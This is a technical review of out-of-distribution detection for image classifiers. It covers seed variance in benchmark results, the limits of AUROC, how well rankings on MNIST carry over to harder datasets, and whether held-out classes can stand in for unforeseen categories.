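Two networks with the same design and training data can be equally accurate and still differ greatly in how well they detect unseen images. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. Their accuracy was about 93%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The paper tested seven detectors on these networks, with house numbers from SVHN as the unseen images. Results for five of them follow. The detection rate is the share of unseen images caught when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones, and the spread is the difference between the best and worst of the ten runs.

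| Detector | Average AUROC | Spread of AUROC | Average detection rate | Spread of detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.858 | 0.033 | 26% | 8 points |
| Maximum logit | 0.844 | 0.048 | 23% | 10 points |
| Local outlier factor | 0.830 | 0.278 | 38% | 50 points |
| Mahalanobis | 0.783 | 0.230 | 26% | 40 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.768 | 0.500 | 19% | 47 points |

Nearest neighbours ranked anywhere from first to last among the seven detectors, depending on the seed. The ranking also depends on the measure. Softmax had the highest average AUROC, but the local outlier factor caught far more unseen images at the fixed threshold.

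Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining leaves the boundaries between known classes nearly unchanged but rearranges the features around them. Distance scores depend on that arrangement, and 5,000 training images per class are few for a feature space with about 2,000 dimensions. Softmax and maximum-logit scores use the classifier's outputs, which changed less.

When Szyc and colleagues pooled the training and test images of CIFAR-100 and divided them anew ten times, accuracy again barely changed, but the maximum logit's detection rate with SVHN as the unseen images varied by 62 percentage points. AUROC with SVHN also rose and fell between the last passes through the training data, after accuracy had levelled off. Drawing a different random sample of 10,000 unseen images changed AUROC by only about 0.01.

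Most of these experiments are cross-dataset tests, but one, by Szyc and colleagues, holds out a class. They trained a text classifier on world, sports and business news and held out science and technology. The softmax score's AUROC varied by 0.36 across eight seeds, while the classifier's accuracy stayed close to 97.5%. Scores based on the classifier's outputs are therefore not always stable.

None of these experiments used MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. In Neal and colleagues' six-digit test, a separate network was trained for each split and AUROC varied little across splits, so the seed probably matters much less on MNIST. But the differences between methods there are just as small, so the seed can still change which method scores highest.

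Szyc and colleagues recommend training several times, reporting confidence intervals and describing every detail of the training. Even ten runs can leave a lot of uncertainty. For nearest neighbours in the table, the standard deviation was 0.149, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly 0.66 to 0.88. Running each class split several times, as Jia and Chan did, helps separate the effect of the seed from that of the held-out classes.

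### Reading AUROC as performance in use

The share of alarms that are right depends on how rare unseen images are, so a user can't work it out from AUROC alone, even when the AUROC is measured correctly. If 100 of 10,000 arriving images are unseen, the earlier detector, which flags 90% of unseen images and 5% of known ones, raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are right.

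In general, if a share π of the images are unseen, the detector catches a share r of them, and a share f of known images cause false alarms, the share of alarms that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Many tests set π to 0.5 by using equal numbers of known and unseen images. Szyc and colleagues used this mix throughout, as did Shafaei and colleagues, who measured accuracy and left users to adjust for how common and how harmful unseen images are in their own application. Accuracy is no more reliable than AUROC when unseen images are rare. In the stream with 100 unseen images, the detector is right about 95% of images, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 99%.

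Two detectors with the same AUROC can also perform very differently in use. Suppose a test has 100 unseen images and 9,900 known ones. Detector A scores 90 of the unseen images above every known image and the other 10 below every known image. Detector B scores all 100 unseen images above 90% of the known images but below the remaining 990. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. With the right threshold, A catches 90 unseen images with no false alarms. B can't catch any without also flagging those 990 known images, so at best about 9% of the images it flags are unseen.

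A more useful report would give the detection rate at a false-alarm rate users could tolerate. For at least half of the alarms in the stream of 10,000 to be right, the detector would have to catch the same 90 unseen images with at most 90 false alarms, or 0.9% of the known images. If unseen images are rarer, the false-alarm rate has to be lower still, and MNIST soon has too few test images to measure it. With six known digits, the test set has about 6,000 known images, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is only about six images.

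## Do results on these datasets carry over to harder images?

Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST carry over only in part. Detectors usually have lower AUROCs on photographs than on digits. More seriously, their ranking changes, so a detector that beats another on digits may lose to it on photographs.

### Thirteen detector scores on digits and photographs

The broadest comparison that includes MNIST is OpenOOD, which Yang and colleagues published in 2022. They put 35 methods into one code base and ran them on nine tests: one on defects in industrial products, four that split a dataset's classes into known and unseen, and four that took the unseen images from other datasets. They used LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, when digits were the known data, the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR and TinyImageNet, and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For methods with adjustable settings, they tried five common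 values and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation images. They ran each method only once because they lacked computing power, and they list the single run as a weakness.

The table gives AUROCs for one group of 13 methods, which compute scores from an already trained classifier. In the first two columns, the network is trained on six classes and the other four are held out. In the last two, it is trained on all ten digits.

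| Detector score | Held-out digits | Held-out CIFAR-10 classes | Digits against notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Digits against photographs and textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.981 | 0.849 | 0.908 | 0.988 |
| ODIN | 0.980 | 0.721 | 0.924 | 0.990 |
| Maximum logit | 0.980 | 0.848 | 0.925 | 0.991 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.975 | 0.869 | 0.965 | 0.967 |
| OpenMax | 0.973 | 0.842 | 0.942 | 0.989 |
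| Softmax | 0.962 | 0.853 | 0.915 | 0.985 |
| GradNorm | 0.945 | 0.648 | 0.766 | 0.964 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.429 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| ViM | 0.888 | 0.835 | 0.946 | 0.990 |
| KL matching | 0.854 | 0.737 | 0.803 | 0.961 |
| ReAct | 0.829 | 0.859 | 0.903 | 0.974 |
| Gram | 0.823 | 0.610 | 0.739 | 0.998 |
| DICE | 0.663 | 0.793 | 0.782 | 0.939 |

ODIN softens the softmax probabilities and slightly alters the image before scoring it. ReAct caps unusually large features, and DICE drops the less important weights of the last layer. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside their usual directions. KL matching compares the predicted probabilities with those typical of each class, and Gram measures how features in the hidden layers vary together.

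Energy, maximum logit, nearest neighbours, OpenMax and softmax are among the six best scores on both held-out digits and held-out CIFAR-10 classes. Their order differs between the two datasets, but their results are so close on both that a single run can't rank them reliably.

Other methods' results change a lot between digits and CIFAR-10. ODIN ties for second place on digits but comes tenth on CIFAR-10, while ReAct rises from eleventh to second. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC drops from 0.898 to 0.429, which is worse than chance. The effect of a training method can also reverse. PixMix, which blends training images with complex patterns, raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 0.909, well above the softmax baseline, but lowered it on digits to 0.939.

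### Is the change in order just noise?

With one run per method, some of these reversals could be accidents. *TriScore* repeated both six-class tests in 2026, and nine of its scores also appear in the 2022 table. The rank correlation between two lists is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Calculated from the published AUROCs of these nine scores, it is:

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
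|---|---|
| MNIST in 2022 and MNIST in 2026 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 in 2022 and CIFAR-10 in 2026 | 0.73 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, both in 2022 | 0.10 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, both in 2026 | 0.20 |

The detectors ranked in a fairly similar order when different researchers used the same dataset four years apart, but the rankings were almost unrelated when the same researchers changed the dataset. With only nine scores, the exact figures are uncertain, but noise alone probably doesn't explain this pattern.

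The network may also be part of the cause, because Yang and colleagues changed it along with the dataset. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) found that the best detector depends heavily on the network's features. On convolutional networks, scores based on the geometry of the features did best when the unfamiliar images differed strongly from the known ones. On a vision transformer, GradNorm and a score based on reconstructing the features were consistently competitive. An experimenter would have to train the same network on both digits and photographs to separate the effect of the images from that of the network.

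CIFAR-10 is a better guide than MNIST to some harder datasets, but not all. Across all 13 scores in the 2022 results, the ranking on held-out CIFAR-10 classes has a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking on CIFAR-100, a closely related dataset, while the MNIST ranking has a correlation of 0.43. For TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 held out, the correlations are 0.52 for CIFAR-10 and 0.50 for MNIST. With so few scores, only the 0.81 correlation is clearly more than chance.

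### Held-out digits are not always the harder test

On MNIST, nine of the 13 scores did better on held-out digits than on notMNIST letters and Fashion-MNIST garments, although researchers often expect held-out classes to be harder to detect because they share the style of the known ones. The softmax score reached 0.962 on the digits and 0.915 on the other two datasets. The Mahalanobis score did better on the other two datasets, with 0.980 compared with 0.898 on the digits.

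One reason may be that some printed letters look like digits. A capital I can look like a 1 and a B like an 8, so a classifier may label them confidently even though they come from another source. Distances between features can still be used to detect an unusual typeface. The two tests also differ in the number of known classes. A network trained on ten digits has more classes that an unfamiliar shape might resemble than a network trained on six.

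On CIFAR-10 the usual expectation held. Eleven of the 13 scores did worse on held-out classes than on images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, made the same comparison on much larger datasets. They trained ResNet-18 on 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and another copy on 217 of the 434 scene categories in Places. They tested each with random noise, images from the other dataset and the held-out half of its own classes. Each test used 10,000 known and 10,000 unfamiliar images. The average AUROCs over five runs for four of the scores were:

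| Known data | Score | Noise | Other dataset | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Softmax | 0.976 | 0.823 | 0.785 |
| ImageNet | ODIN | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.852 |
| ImageNet | OpenMax | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.741 |
| ImageNet | Mahalanobis | 0.886 | 0.592 | 0.689 |
| Places | Softmax | 0.758 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| Places | ODIN | 0.889 | 0.499 | 0.474 |
| Places | OpenMax | 0.992 | 0.797 | 0.625 |
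| Places | Mahalanobis | 0.996 | 0.693 | 0.714 |

Held-out classes were the hardest test for the first three scores, but the Mahalanobis score detected them more easily than images from the other dataset. On digits, the pattern was reversed. So whether a held-out class is the harder test depends on both the detector and the data.

The ranking also changed between these two large photo collections. ODIN was the best of the four on ImageNet and close to chance on Places. Roady and colleagues link the weak results on Places to the classifier, which labelled only 55% of the known scenes correctly, compared with 78% of the known ImageNet images.

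They also trained networks with added "background" images from outside the known classes. For the ImageNet network, this raised the softmax score's AUROC from 0.823 to 0.910 when the unfamiliar images came from another dataset, but only from 0.785 to 0.795 when they came from held-out classes. The other dataset was Places, which also supplied the background images, so much of the larger gain may come from the network having already seen images from that source.

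### What makes a dataset harder

Photographs have more pixels than MNIST images, but how varied they are may matter more. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) tried to separate the two effects in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, an earlier version of the paper on testing with three datasets. They ran each method on 308 combinations of datasets, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, notMNIST, four collections of colour photographs and two kinds of noise. They measured accuracy on equal numbers of known and unfamiliar images, so random guessing would score 50%.

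Thresholding an autoencoder's reconstruction error detected unfamiliar images almost perfectly when MNIST was the known data, but its accuracy dropped quickly on more complex images. On the larger photographs, every method's average accuracy was between 60% and 78%. A network trained to separate the known images from one other dataset did so almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 68% when the unfamiliar images came from a third dataset.

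Most methods did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images, of the same size, but a tenth as many classes. Nearest-neighbour distances between raw pixels worked better on STL10, which has ten classes at 96 by 96 pixels, than on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes at 64 by 64. Shafaei and colleagues concluded that the number of classes affected accuracy more than the number of pixels.

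The softmax score works poorly on images that fit several known classes, and this problem is more serious on large datasets because they often contain many similar classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite earlier experiments in which switching to the maximum logit raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on some large datasets but made little difference on CIFAR-10. MNIST has few ambiguous digits, so tests on it reveal little of this weakness.

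Current networks achieve far higher accuracies than those reported in 2018, but detection results still vary widely depending on which unfamiliar images are used. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* uses ImageNet as the known data and reports an average AUROC over eight networks that ranges from 0.816 to 0.989 across test sets. Some of the difficulty comes from flawed test sets, in which supposedly unseen images show known objects. The best detector reached only 0.833 on the hardest set, but the best result was 0.913 on a sample of 235 images from which people had removed everything showing a known object.

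### Why the main benchmark dropped MNIST

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues revised OpenOOD and removed MNIST as a source of known images, arguing that larger datasets such as ImageNet matter more. They also dropped the class splits. They accept that these suit the study of near OOD input, but object that dividing a dataset leaves fewer known and unfamiliar classes and makes the problem less realistic. Instead, they train on all of CIFAR-10 and use CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar input. Both datasets come from the same larger collection, so their style is nearly the same.

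Each network was trained three times, except on the full ImageNet, and no detector was best everywhere. On near OOD images, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.906 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.711 for ImageNet. ASH, which removes some of the features and rescales the rest, had an AUROC of 0.753 for CIFAR-10 and 0.782 for ImageNet.

The revision also changed two conclusions from 2022. Yang and colleagues had singled out the nearest-neighbour score as working well on both simple and realistic data, and its near-OOD result on ImageNet, 0.808, was the highest of the 13 scores. After Zhang and colleagues switched to harder unfamiliar images, it fell below the softmax score's 0.760. The Mahalanobis score improved from 0.665 to 0.842 on CIFAR-10, with the same two near-OOD datasets and the same type of network. Its 0.429 on held-out CIFAR-10 classes in 2022 may therefore be partly due to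 that particular run.

Recent work mostly follows the revised benchmark. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) compares detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and van den Bergh and colleagues treat CIFAR as their small-scale test. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, criticises both MNIST and CIFAR for low resolution, limited variety and contamination. But Valdenegro-Toro still lists MNIST against Fashion-MNIST among the common pairs for basic research.

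MNIST is also still used as unfamiliar input for classifiers of photographs, but a detector that ranks high on it can rank low on unfamiliar photographs. In *TriScore*'s tests with CIFAR-10 as the known data, ODIN was the best of 16 detectors at recognising MNIST digits as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.966, but ranked thirteenth on TinyImageNet.

### Fashion-MNIST beside tissue and satellite images

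Many practical systems are trained on images that all look alike, for example from one type of microscope. Their training data is more like Fashion-MNIST than CIFAR-10, whose classes range from frogs to trucks. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied eight datasets of similar-looking images, including Fashion-MNIST, colon tissue, satellite images and photographs of food. They held out about a third of the classes in each dataset, including three of the ten in Fashion-MNIST.

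They measured how many directions a trained network's features vary in, using the effective rank:

r = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Here p_i is the share of the total variation in direction i. The value of r is 7 if seven directions each hold a seventh of the variation, and 1 if one direction holds all of it. On six of the eight datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, r was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of known classes, although the network had 2,048 features. Training had removed nearly everything that didn't help tell the known classes apart, much as Long and colleagues' theorem predicts. Fashion-MNIST shares this property with the tissue and satellite images, despite its tiny pictures.

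Averaged over the eight datasets, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.912 on images of an entirely different kind but only 0.724 on held-out classes. Yang, Kar and colleagues found an even wider gap, 0.996 against 0.623, when they computed the same score from the features of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a broad range of images, without training it further. They regard detecting held-out classes in such datasets as largely unsolved.

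Results on larger photographs aren't necessarily a better guide to how a detector will do on medical images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that in *OpenMIBOOD*, which covers 14 medical datasets and 24 detectors, detectors that work well on everyday photographs often failed on medical images. Scores based on features mostly did better there than scores based on probabilities. A developer of a medical detector needs to test it on held-out classes from medical data, even if it does well on ImageNet.

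### Cheap repeats and visible failures

Small datasets make it practical to repeat experiments. Zhang and colleagues could not repeat training on the full ImageNet, and three of their methods needed too much computing power to run on it. Roady and colleagues left out a method that trains a separate classifier for each class, because it would have required 1,000 networks for ImageNet and 434 for Places, compared with ten for MNIST. Repeats are especially useful for distance scores, which can change greatly with the random seed.

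MNIST also lets researchers see where a detector goes wrong. Roady and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with only two features in one layer, so they could plot each image as a point and colour the region each detector accepts. The softmax score accepts regions that stretch indefinitely far from the training images, which many researchers had considered a flaw. But when they added Fashion-MNIST garments to the plot, few landed in those distant regions. Most lay around the origin, where both features are close to zero, so how a detector treats that area matters more. A network with hundreds of features can't be plotted directly like this, and its features may behave differently.

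*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) makes a similar division, measuring detection on CIFAR and a subset of ImageNet but using digits for a case study of explanations. The case study treats 0 to 5 as known and holds out 6 to 9. Readers can judge whether an explanation of why a 9 is not a 4 makes sense.

### What a success and a failure on digits show

A high AUROC on held-out digits shows that the code works and that the detector can recognise at least some unfamiliar shapes. It is weak evidence about photographs, as shown by ODIN's fall from 0.980 to 0.721. Testing only on digits can also hide an improvement. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests a detector that fits a separate sphere around each known class, with two classes known and eight unseen. With the digits 0 and 2 known, the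 detector reached 0.968, slightly below an older method's 0.976, so this test alone would give no reason to prefer it. With T-shirts and pullovers known, it reached 0.967 and the next best method 0.833. With aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10 known, the figures were 0.901 and 0.761.

A failure on digits can disprove a general claim, such as that unfamiliar images always have a low likelihood, but it doesn't show that the detector is useless on other datasets. CutPaste, which learns from images with a patch cut out and pasted back, scored 0.465 on held-out digits in the 2022 comparison and 0.840 on held-out CIFAR-10 classes.

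A poor result on MNIST doesn't always reflect the method, either. On held-out digits, ReAct's AUROC was 0.829 in a 2022 test and 0.957 in *TriScore*'s 2026 test, while DICE's was 0.663 in the first and 0.924 in the second. Differences in the digits held out, the training or the settings must account for these gaps, so a researcher should check all three before rejecting a detector for doing badly on MNIST.

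## Can a hidden class stand for a category nobody foresaw?

The case for using a held-out digit or garment as a substitute for an unforeseen category rests on three claims: the detector has never seen the class, the held-out images have the same style as the known ones, and the labels make clear which images the detector should flag. All three are largely true of MNIST, but a held-out 9 is still a category that people knew about in advance.

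When a network is trained on the digits 0 through 8, its training images include no whole 9, but they include most of the strokes in one, drawn by the same writers and at the same scale and position. Some training methods add shapes that are even closer to a 9. Jia and Chan's pretraining, for example, turns every training image upside down, and an upside-down 6 looks much like a 9, so the network is trained on 9-like shapes even if the researcher removed every 9 from the data.

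The people who built the test also knew about the 9 from the start and prepared it like the other digits, whereas an unforeseen symbol might not fit the frame. People who design detectors know the ten digits well too. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, surveyed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found that 56% used MNIST. Even a researcher who never tunes a detector on 9s probably chooses among methods that became popular partly because they worked on these digits.

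Keeping the style constant is the main strength of the design, though classes within one dataset still differ in incidental ways, such as a 1 having less ink than an 8. The constant style also makes the test unlike many real cases, where a new product may come with a new photographer and a new background.

The labels show which class an image belongs to, but not whether a system should reject it. If a program trained without pullovers calls one a T-shirt, that is an error in a stock count but harmless when separating tops from shoes. In similar examples from Recalcati and colleagues, a network trained on types of scene labelled a photograph from ImageNet's "alp" class as a mountain, and one from "mountain tent" as a campsite. A conventional cross-dataset test counts both images as unseen, although most users would accept the answers. Class splits at least avoid the worst labelling problems.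 Balachandran cites a 2023 study which found that in some popular test sets for ImageNet, more than half of the supposedly unseen images show known objects.

### Rewards for irrelevant differences

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that holding out classes is still better than the usual cross-dataset test. In their view, what counts as an anomaly depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies rooms, but a program that recognises objects should call it a bed, and would be biased if the odd location made it less certain. A detector should therefore react to changes that matter for the task and ignore others, such as a different camera, whereas cross-dataset tests reward it for noticing either kind.

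To show how little such a test can require, they built a detector that uses only pixel values. It fits a mixture of three normal distributions to each colour channel of CIFAR-10 and scores images by likelihood. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random scores equals the share of unseen images. The pixel detector scored between 0.968 and 0.998 on four of five foreign image sets. On the fifth, mostly plain patches cut from pictures of scenes, it scored 0.581, but a measure of how many edges an image contains reached about 0.875. When they held out each CIFAR-10 class in turn, the pixel detector averaged 0.112, where chance is 0.10.

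Ahmed and Courville recommend this last design, and name MNIST as one dataset that suits it. They advise against the one-class setting, because practical one-class problems usually involve subtle variations of one object and not nine quite different ones. They ran their own tests on CIFAR-10, on STL-10 and on five groups of similar ImageNet classes. They also tried training the network to recognise how far an image had been rotated, hoping that it would learn more about shape. The average precision of the softmax score was:

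| Classes | Chance | Ordinary training | With rotation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.100 | 0.349 | 0.402 |
| STL-10 (10) | 0.100 | 0.211 | 0.244 |
| Hounds (12) | 0.083 | 0.239 | 0.247 |
| Cars (10) | 0.100 | 0.215 | 0.217 |
| Snakes (9) | 0.111 | 0.186 | 0.202 |
| Spiders (6) | 0.167 | 0.212 | 0.229 |
| Fungi (6) | 0.167 | 0.426 | 0.442 |

The scores are far below those of the pixel detector on foreign datasets, and for spiders they are barely above chance. The rotation task clearly helped on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but the gains for hounds, cars and fungi are within the variation between training runs. On digits, the rotation task would have the problem that an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

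### An average over ten chosen classes

Holding out every class in turn spares the experimenter from picking one, but the result still depends on which ten classes the dataset's creators picked. On CIFAR-10, the softmax score's average precision was 0.49 for deer and 0.14 for automobiles, probably because trucks were among the known classes. Similarly, the average across Fashion-MNIST's classes would probably be higher if its creators had put shirts and T-shirts in one class.

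Ahmed and Courville recommend testing on several splits, because a single split might favour a detector that exploits the quirks of particular classes. For example, ringneck snakes are small, so most photographs show them in somebody's hand, and race cars usually appear on race tracks. Repeating the test averages over the quirks of the classes in the dataset, but not over those of categories outside it.

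The average would be a fair estimate for the next new category if that category and the original ten had all been drawn at random from the same list. Even then, the estimate would be rough. The ten results for CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so their average has a standard error of about 0.035. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.004 for this average, but that covers only the variation from retraining on the same classes. The ten digits are also the complete set that people use to write numbers, not a random sample of symbols, so an eleventh symbol would have to come from somewhere else.

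### Unusual features and unsure classifiers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the detectors themselves. A distance score measures whether an image has unusual features, and a softmax score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different source than the training data. Li and colleagues give examples of four ways in which this matters:

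- **Unseen images with ordinary features.** They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.
- **Useful features among irrelevant ones.** For networks trained on ImageNet, they looked for the feature directions that best separated the known images from a particular unseen set. Using only those directions raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one unseen set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them in advance.
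- **Ambiguous known images.** Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, which makes the classifier unsure. When the known images were all of this kind, the AUROC against unseen classes was only about 0.6.
- **Unseen images with confident labels.** Across 14 ImageNet networks, scores based on the logits had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

The experiment with dogs is also a held-out-class test, and its result depends on which other classes are known. If horses and deer had also been known, the network would have had to learn more of the differences between animals, and dogs might have stood out. Similarly, detecting a held-out 9 shows that the features that separate the other nine digits also respond to a 9, but it is weak evidence that they would respond to a symbol that differs from the digits in some other way.

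Li and colleagues find that the common remedies don't solve the problem of unforeseen categories. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Another remedy is to estimate how uncertain the network's weights are, for example by training several networks and comparing them. But this uncertainty shrinks as training data from the known classes grow, even though just as many categories remain unseen.

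Generative models have a related problem. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, known values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unseen values follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The correct model of the known data ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model with its mean far below zero fits the known data terribly, but it ranks larger values as less likely, and its AUROC is about 0.92. A better model of the known data can therefore be a worse detector. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unseen rises with the ratio

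p(x | unseen) / p(x | known)

Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that likelihood ratios are a principled way to detect unfamiliar input, not just a fix for the problems with likelihood. But a model of the known data supplies only the ratio's denominator. The numerator requires a model of unseen images, such as the one Ren and colleagues trained on garment images with added noise, so somebody still has to guess what unseen images might be like.

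Li and colleagues show convincingly that a classifier-based detector is not guaranteed to notice unseen classes, but their experiments don't fully support their conclusion that the whole approach is flawed with no easy fix. They estimate the "irreducible" part of the error with a linear classifier on the last layer's features, much like Long and colleagues' separability probe. A nonlinear classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might separate more of the unseen examples from the known ones. A network with three known classes also needs to learn unusually little fine detail, and Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes usually helps. But the largest pretrained network they tested still had an irreducible error of over 5% on unseen classes similar to ImageNet's.

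In response to the paper, Balachandran describes the two findings as complementary. Removing a leaked class repairs a faulty test, but the gap that Li and colleagues describe remains on clean tests. In 19 clean settings, Balachandran found that a classifier trained with labelled unseen examples had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and that no detector without such labels closed the gap.

### A familiar digit in an unfamiliar style

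A detector can also wrongly flag an image from a known class because its style is unusual. Splitting a dataset by class rarely reveals this mistake, since the style stays the same. Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023) produced the mistake with digits in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*. They trained a classifier on 60,000 MNIST digits blended into patches of colour images, plus about 2,000 coloured digits on coloured backgrounds. The second style made up only 3.2% of the training data, but the classifier was about equally accurate on both styles, at 90% and 91%.

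A good detector should not flag the rarer style, so its AUROC for telling that style from the mixed test images should be about 0.5. All four existing detectors, including the softmax and Mahalanobis scores, had AUROCs above 0.5. Kaur and colleagues conclude that detectors learn the training distribution when they should learn the intended one, which covers the known classes in any style the classifier should be able to handle.

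For digits, they propose a detector that works in four steps.

1. Divide the image into segments.
2. Discard the segments far from the centre, and turn the rest into a black-and-white shape.
3. Compare this shape with one reference image of each digit.
4. Flag the image if even the closest reference is too different.

This detector had an AUROC below 0.5 for the rarer style, and a false-alarm rate of 2.95%. It did less well at detecting garments from Fashion-MNIST. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the known digits, it detected 45% of them, compared with 57% for the Mahalanobis score and 23% for softmax. It also requires knowing that the digit is in the centre. Kaur and colleagues did not hold out a digit, and the method might miss a 9 that resembles the reference image of a 4.

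Ignoring the background can also improve detection. Using a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, five existing detectors caught only 23% to 42% of pictures that showed water or land but no bird. A detector that first picked out the pixels belonging to a bird caught 99%.

### Separating new categories from new styles

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, measure reactions to style and category separately. For a network trained on ImageNet, the new styles are known objects in artworks or in photographs spoiled by noise, blur or simulated weather. The new categories come from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which has an easy group and a hard group that is more similar to the known classes. They ran a similar test with bird species. The AUROCs, averaged over five runs, were:

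| Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known objects, spoiled photographs | 0.646 | 0.679 | 0.681 |
| Known objects, artworks | 0.805 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| New objects, easy | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.798 |
| New objects, hard | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| New bird species, easy | 0.881 | 0.883 | 0.888 |
| New bird species, hard | 0.794 | 0.793 | 0.791 |

Replacing softmax with energy raised the AUROC for artworks by 0.065 but changed the results for new categories by less than 0.01. The energy score separated artworks of known objects from ordinary photographs more reliably than it did photographs of new objects. In a cross-dataset test, where style and category change together, energy could therefore look like a better detector of new categories when it is only more sensitive to style.

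Flagging an artwork is useful if the classifier would have mislabelled it. Wang and colleagues therefore propose outlier-aware accuracy, which counts a success when the detector accepts an image that the classifier labels correctly, or rejects an image in a new style that the classifier would have mislabelled. Averaged over all thresholds, this accuracy was 0.661 for softmax and 0.655 for energy, so energy's greater sensitivity to style brought no benefit by this measure.

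They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on foreign images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it raised the maximum logit's average AUROC on six foreign datasets from 0.944 to 0.986. But when the foreign training images were pictures of scenes, it lowered the AUROC for the easy new birds from 0.883 to 0.792. Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure works better the more closely the foreign training images resemble the unseen test images. Developers can't check this resemblance if they can't predict the next category.

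### Tests that come closer to real novelty

Grading unseen classes by their similarity to the known ones shows how quickly a detector gets worse as the resemblance increases. Wang and colleagues, for example, sort bird species into easy and hard groups by attributes such as beak shape, and the AUROC differs by about 0.09 between the groups. This grading assumes that the chosen attributes are the ones the network uses.

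Recalcati and colleagues graded classes by meaning. Their network knew 365 types of scene from Places, and most of the unseen images came from ImageNet. In one version of the test, they used WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, to find ImageNet classes close enough to a known scene to count as known. In another, they sorted the classes by hand and added images from a second collection of scenes. They compared several detectors, including the maximum logit and a one-class SVM fitted to the network's features:

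| Test | Maximum logit | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers as the unseen images | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| All ImageNet classes that Places lacks | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| WordNet grading, 140 ImageNet classes counted as known | 0.663 | 0.695 |
| Grading by hand | 0.759 | 0.675 |

The one-class SVM was ahead in the first three tests but behind when people did the grading, so the choice of grading can decide which detector looks better. Both grading methods have weaknesses. WordNet doesn't capture the link between a bed and a bedroom, and it compares meanings, but networks can be misled by appearance. The scene network labelled towers, lighthouses and telescopes as bank vaults, apparently because they are round. People can take appearance into account, but Recalcati and colleagues suspect that they excused some of the network's mistakes in their own labelling, for example with animals.

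Grading digits by meaning would be useless, because 8 is next to 9 in value but 4 looks more like 9. Researchers would have to grade by shape, and how similar two shapes are depends on how the images are represented. Any kind of grading also requires examples of the unseen classes.

Another option is to use classes that became available only after a cut-off date. Ren and colleagues did this with the DNA of newly discovered bacteria, so the dates of discovery, rather than the researchers, determined which classes were unseen. But the later bacteria were already known by 2019, when the researchers did their work. The test also assumes that future discoveries will differ from known bacteria about as much as the later bacteria differed from the earlier ones. Ahmed and Courville mention an earlier test that used classes dropped from later versions of ImageNet. Those classes were absent from the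 training data, but researchers already knew about them, and the test relied on a single fixed split.

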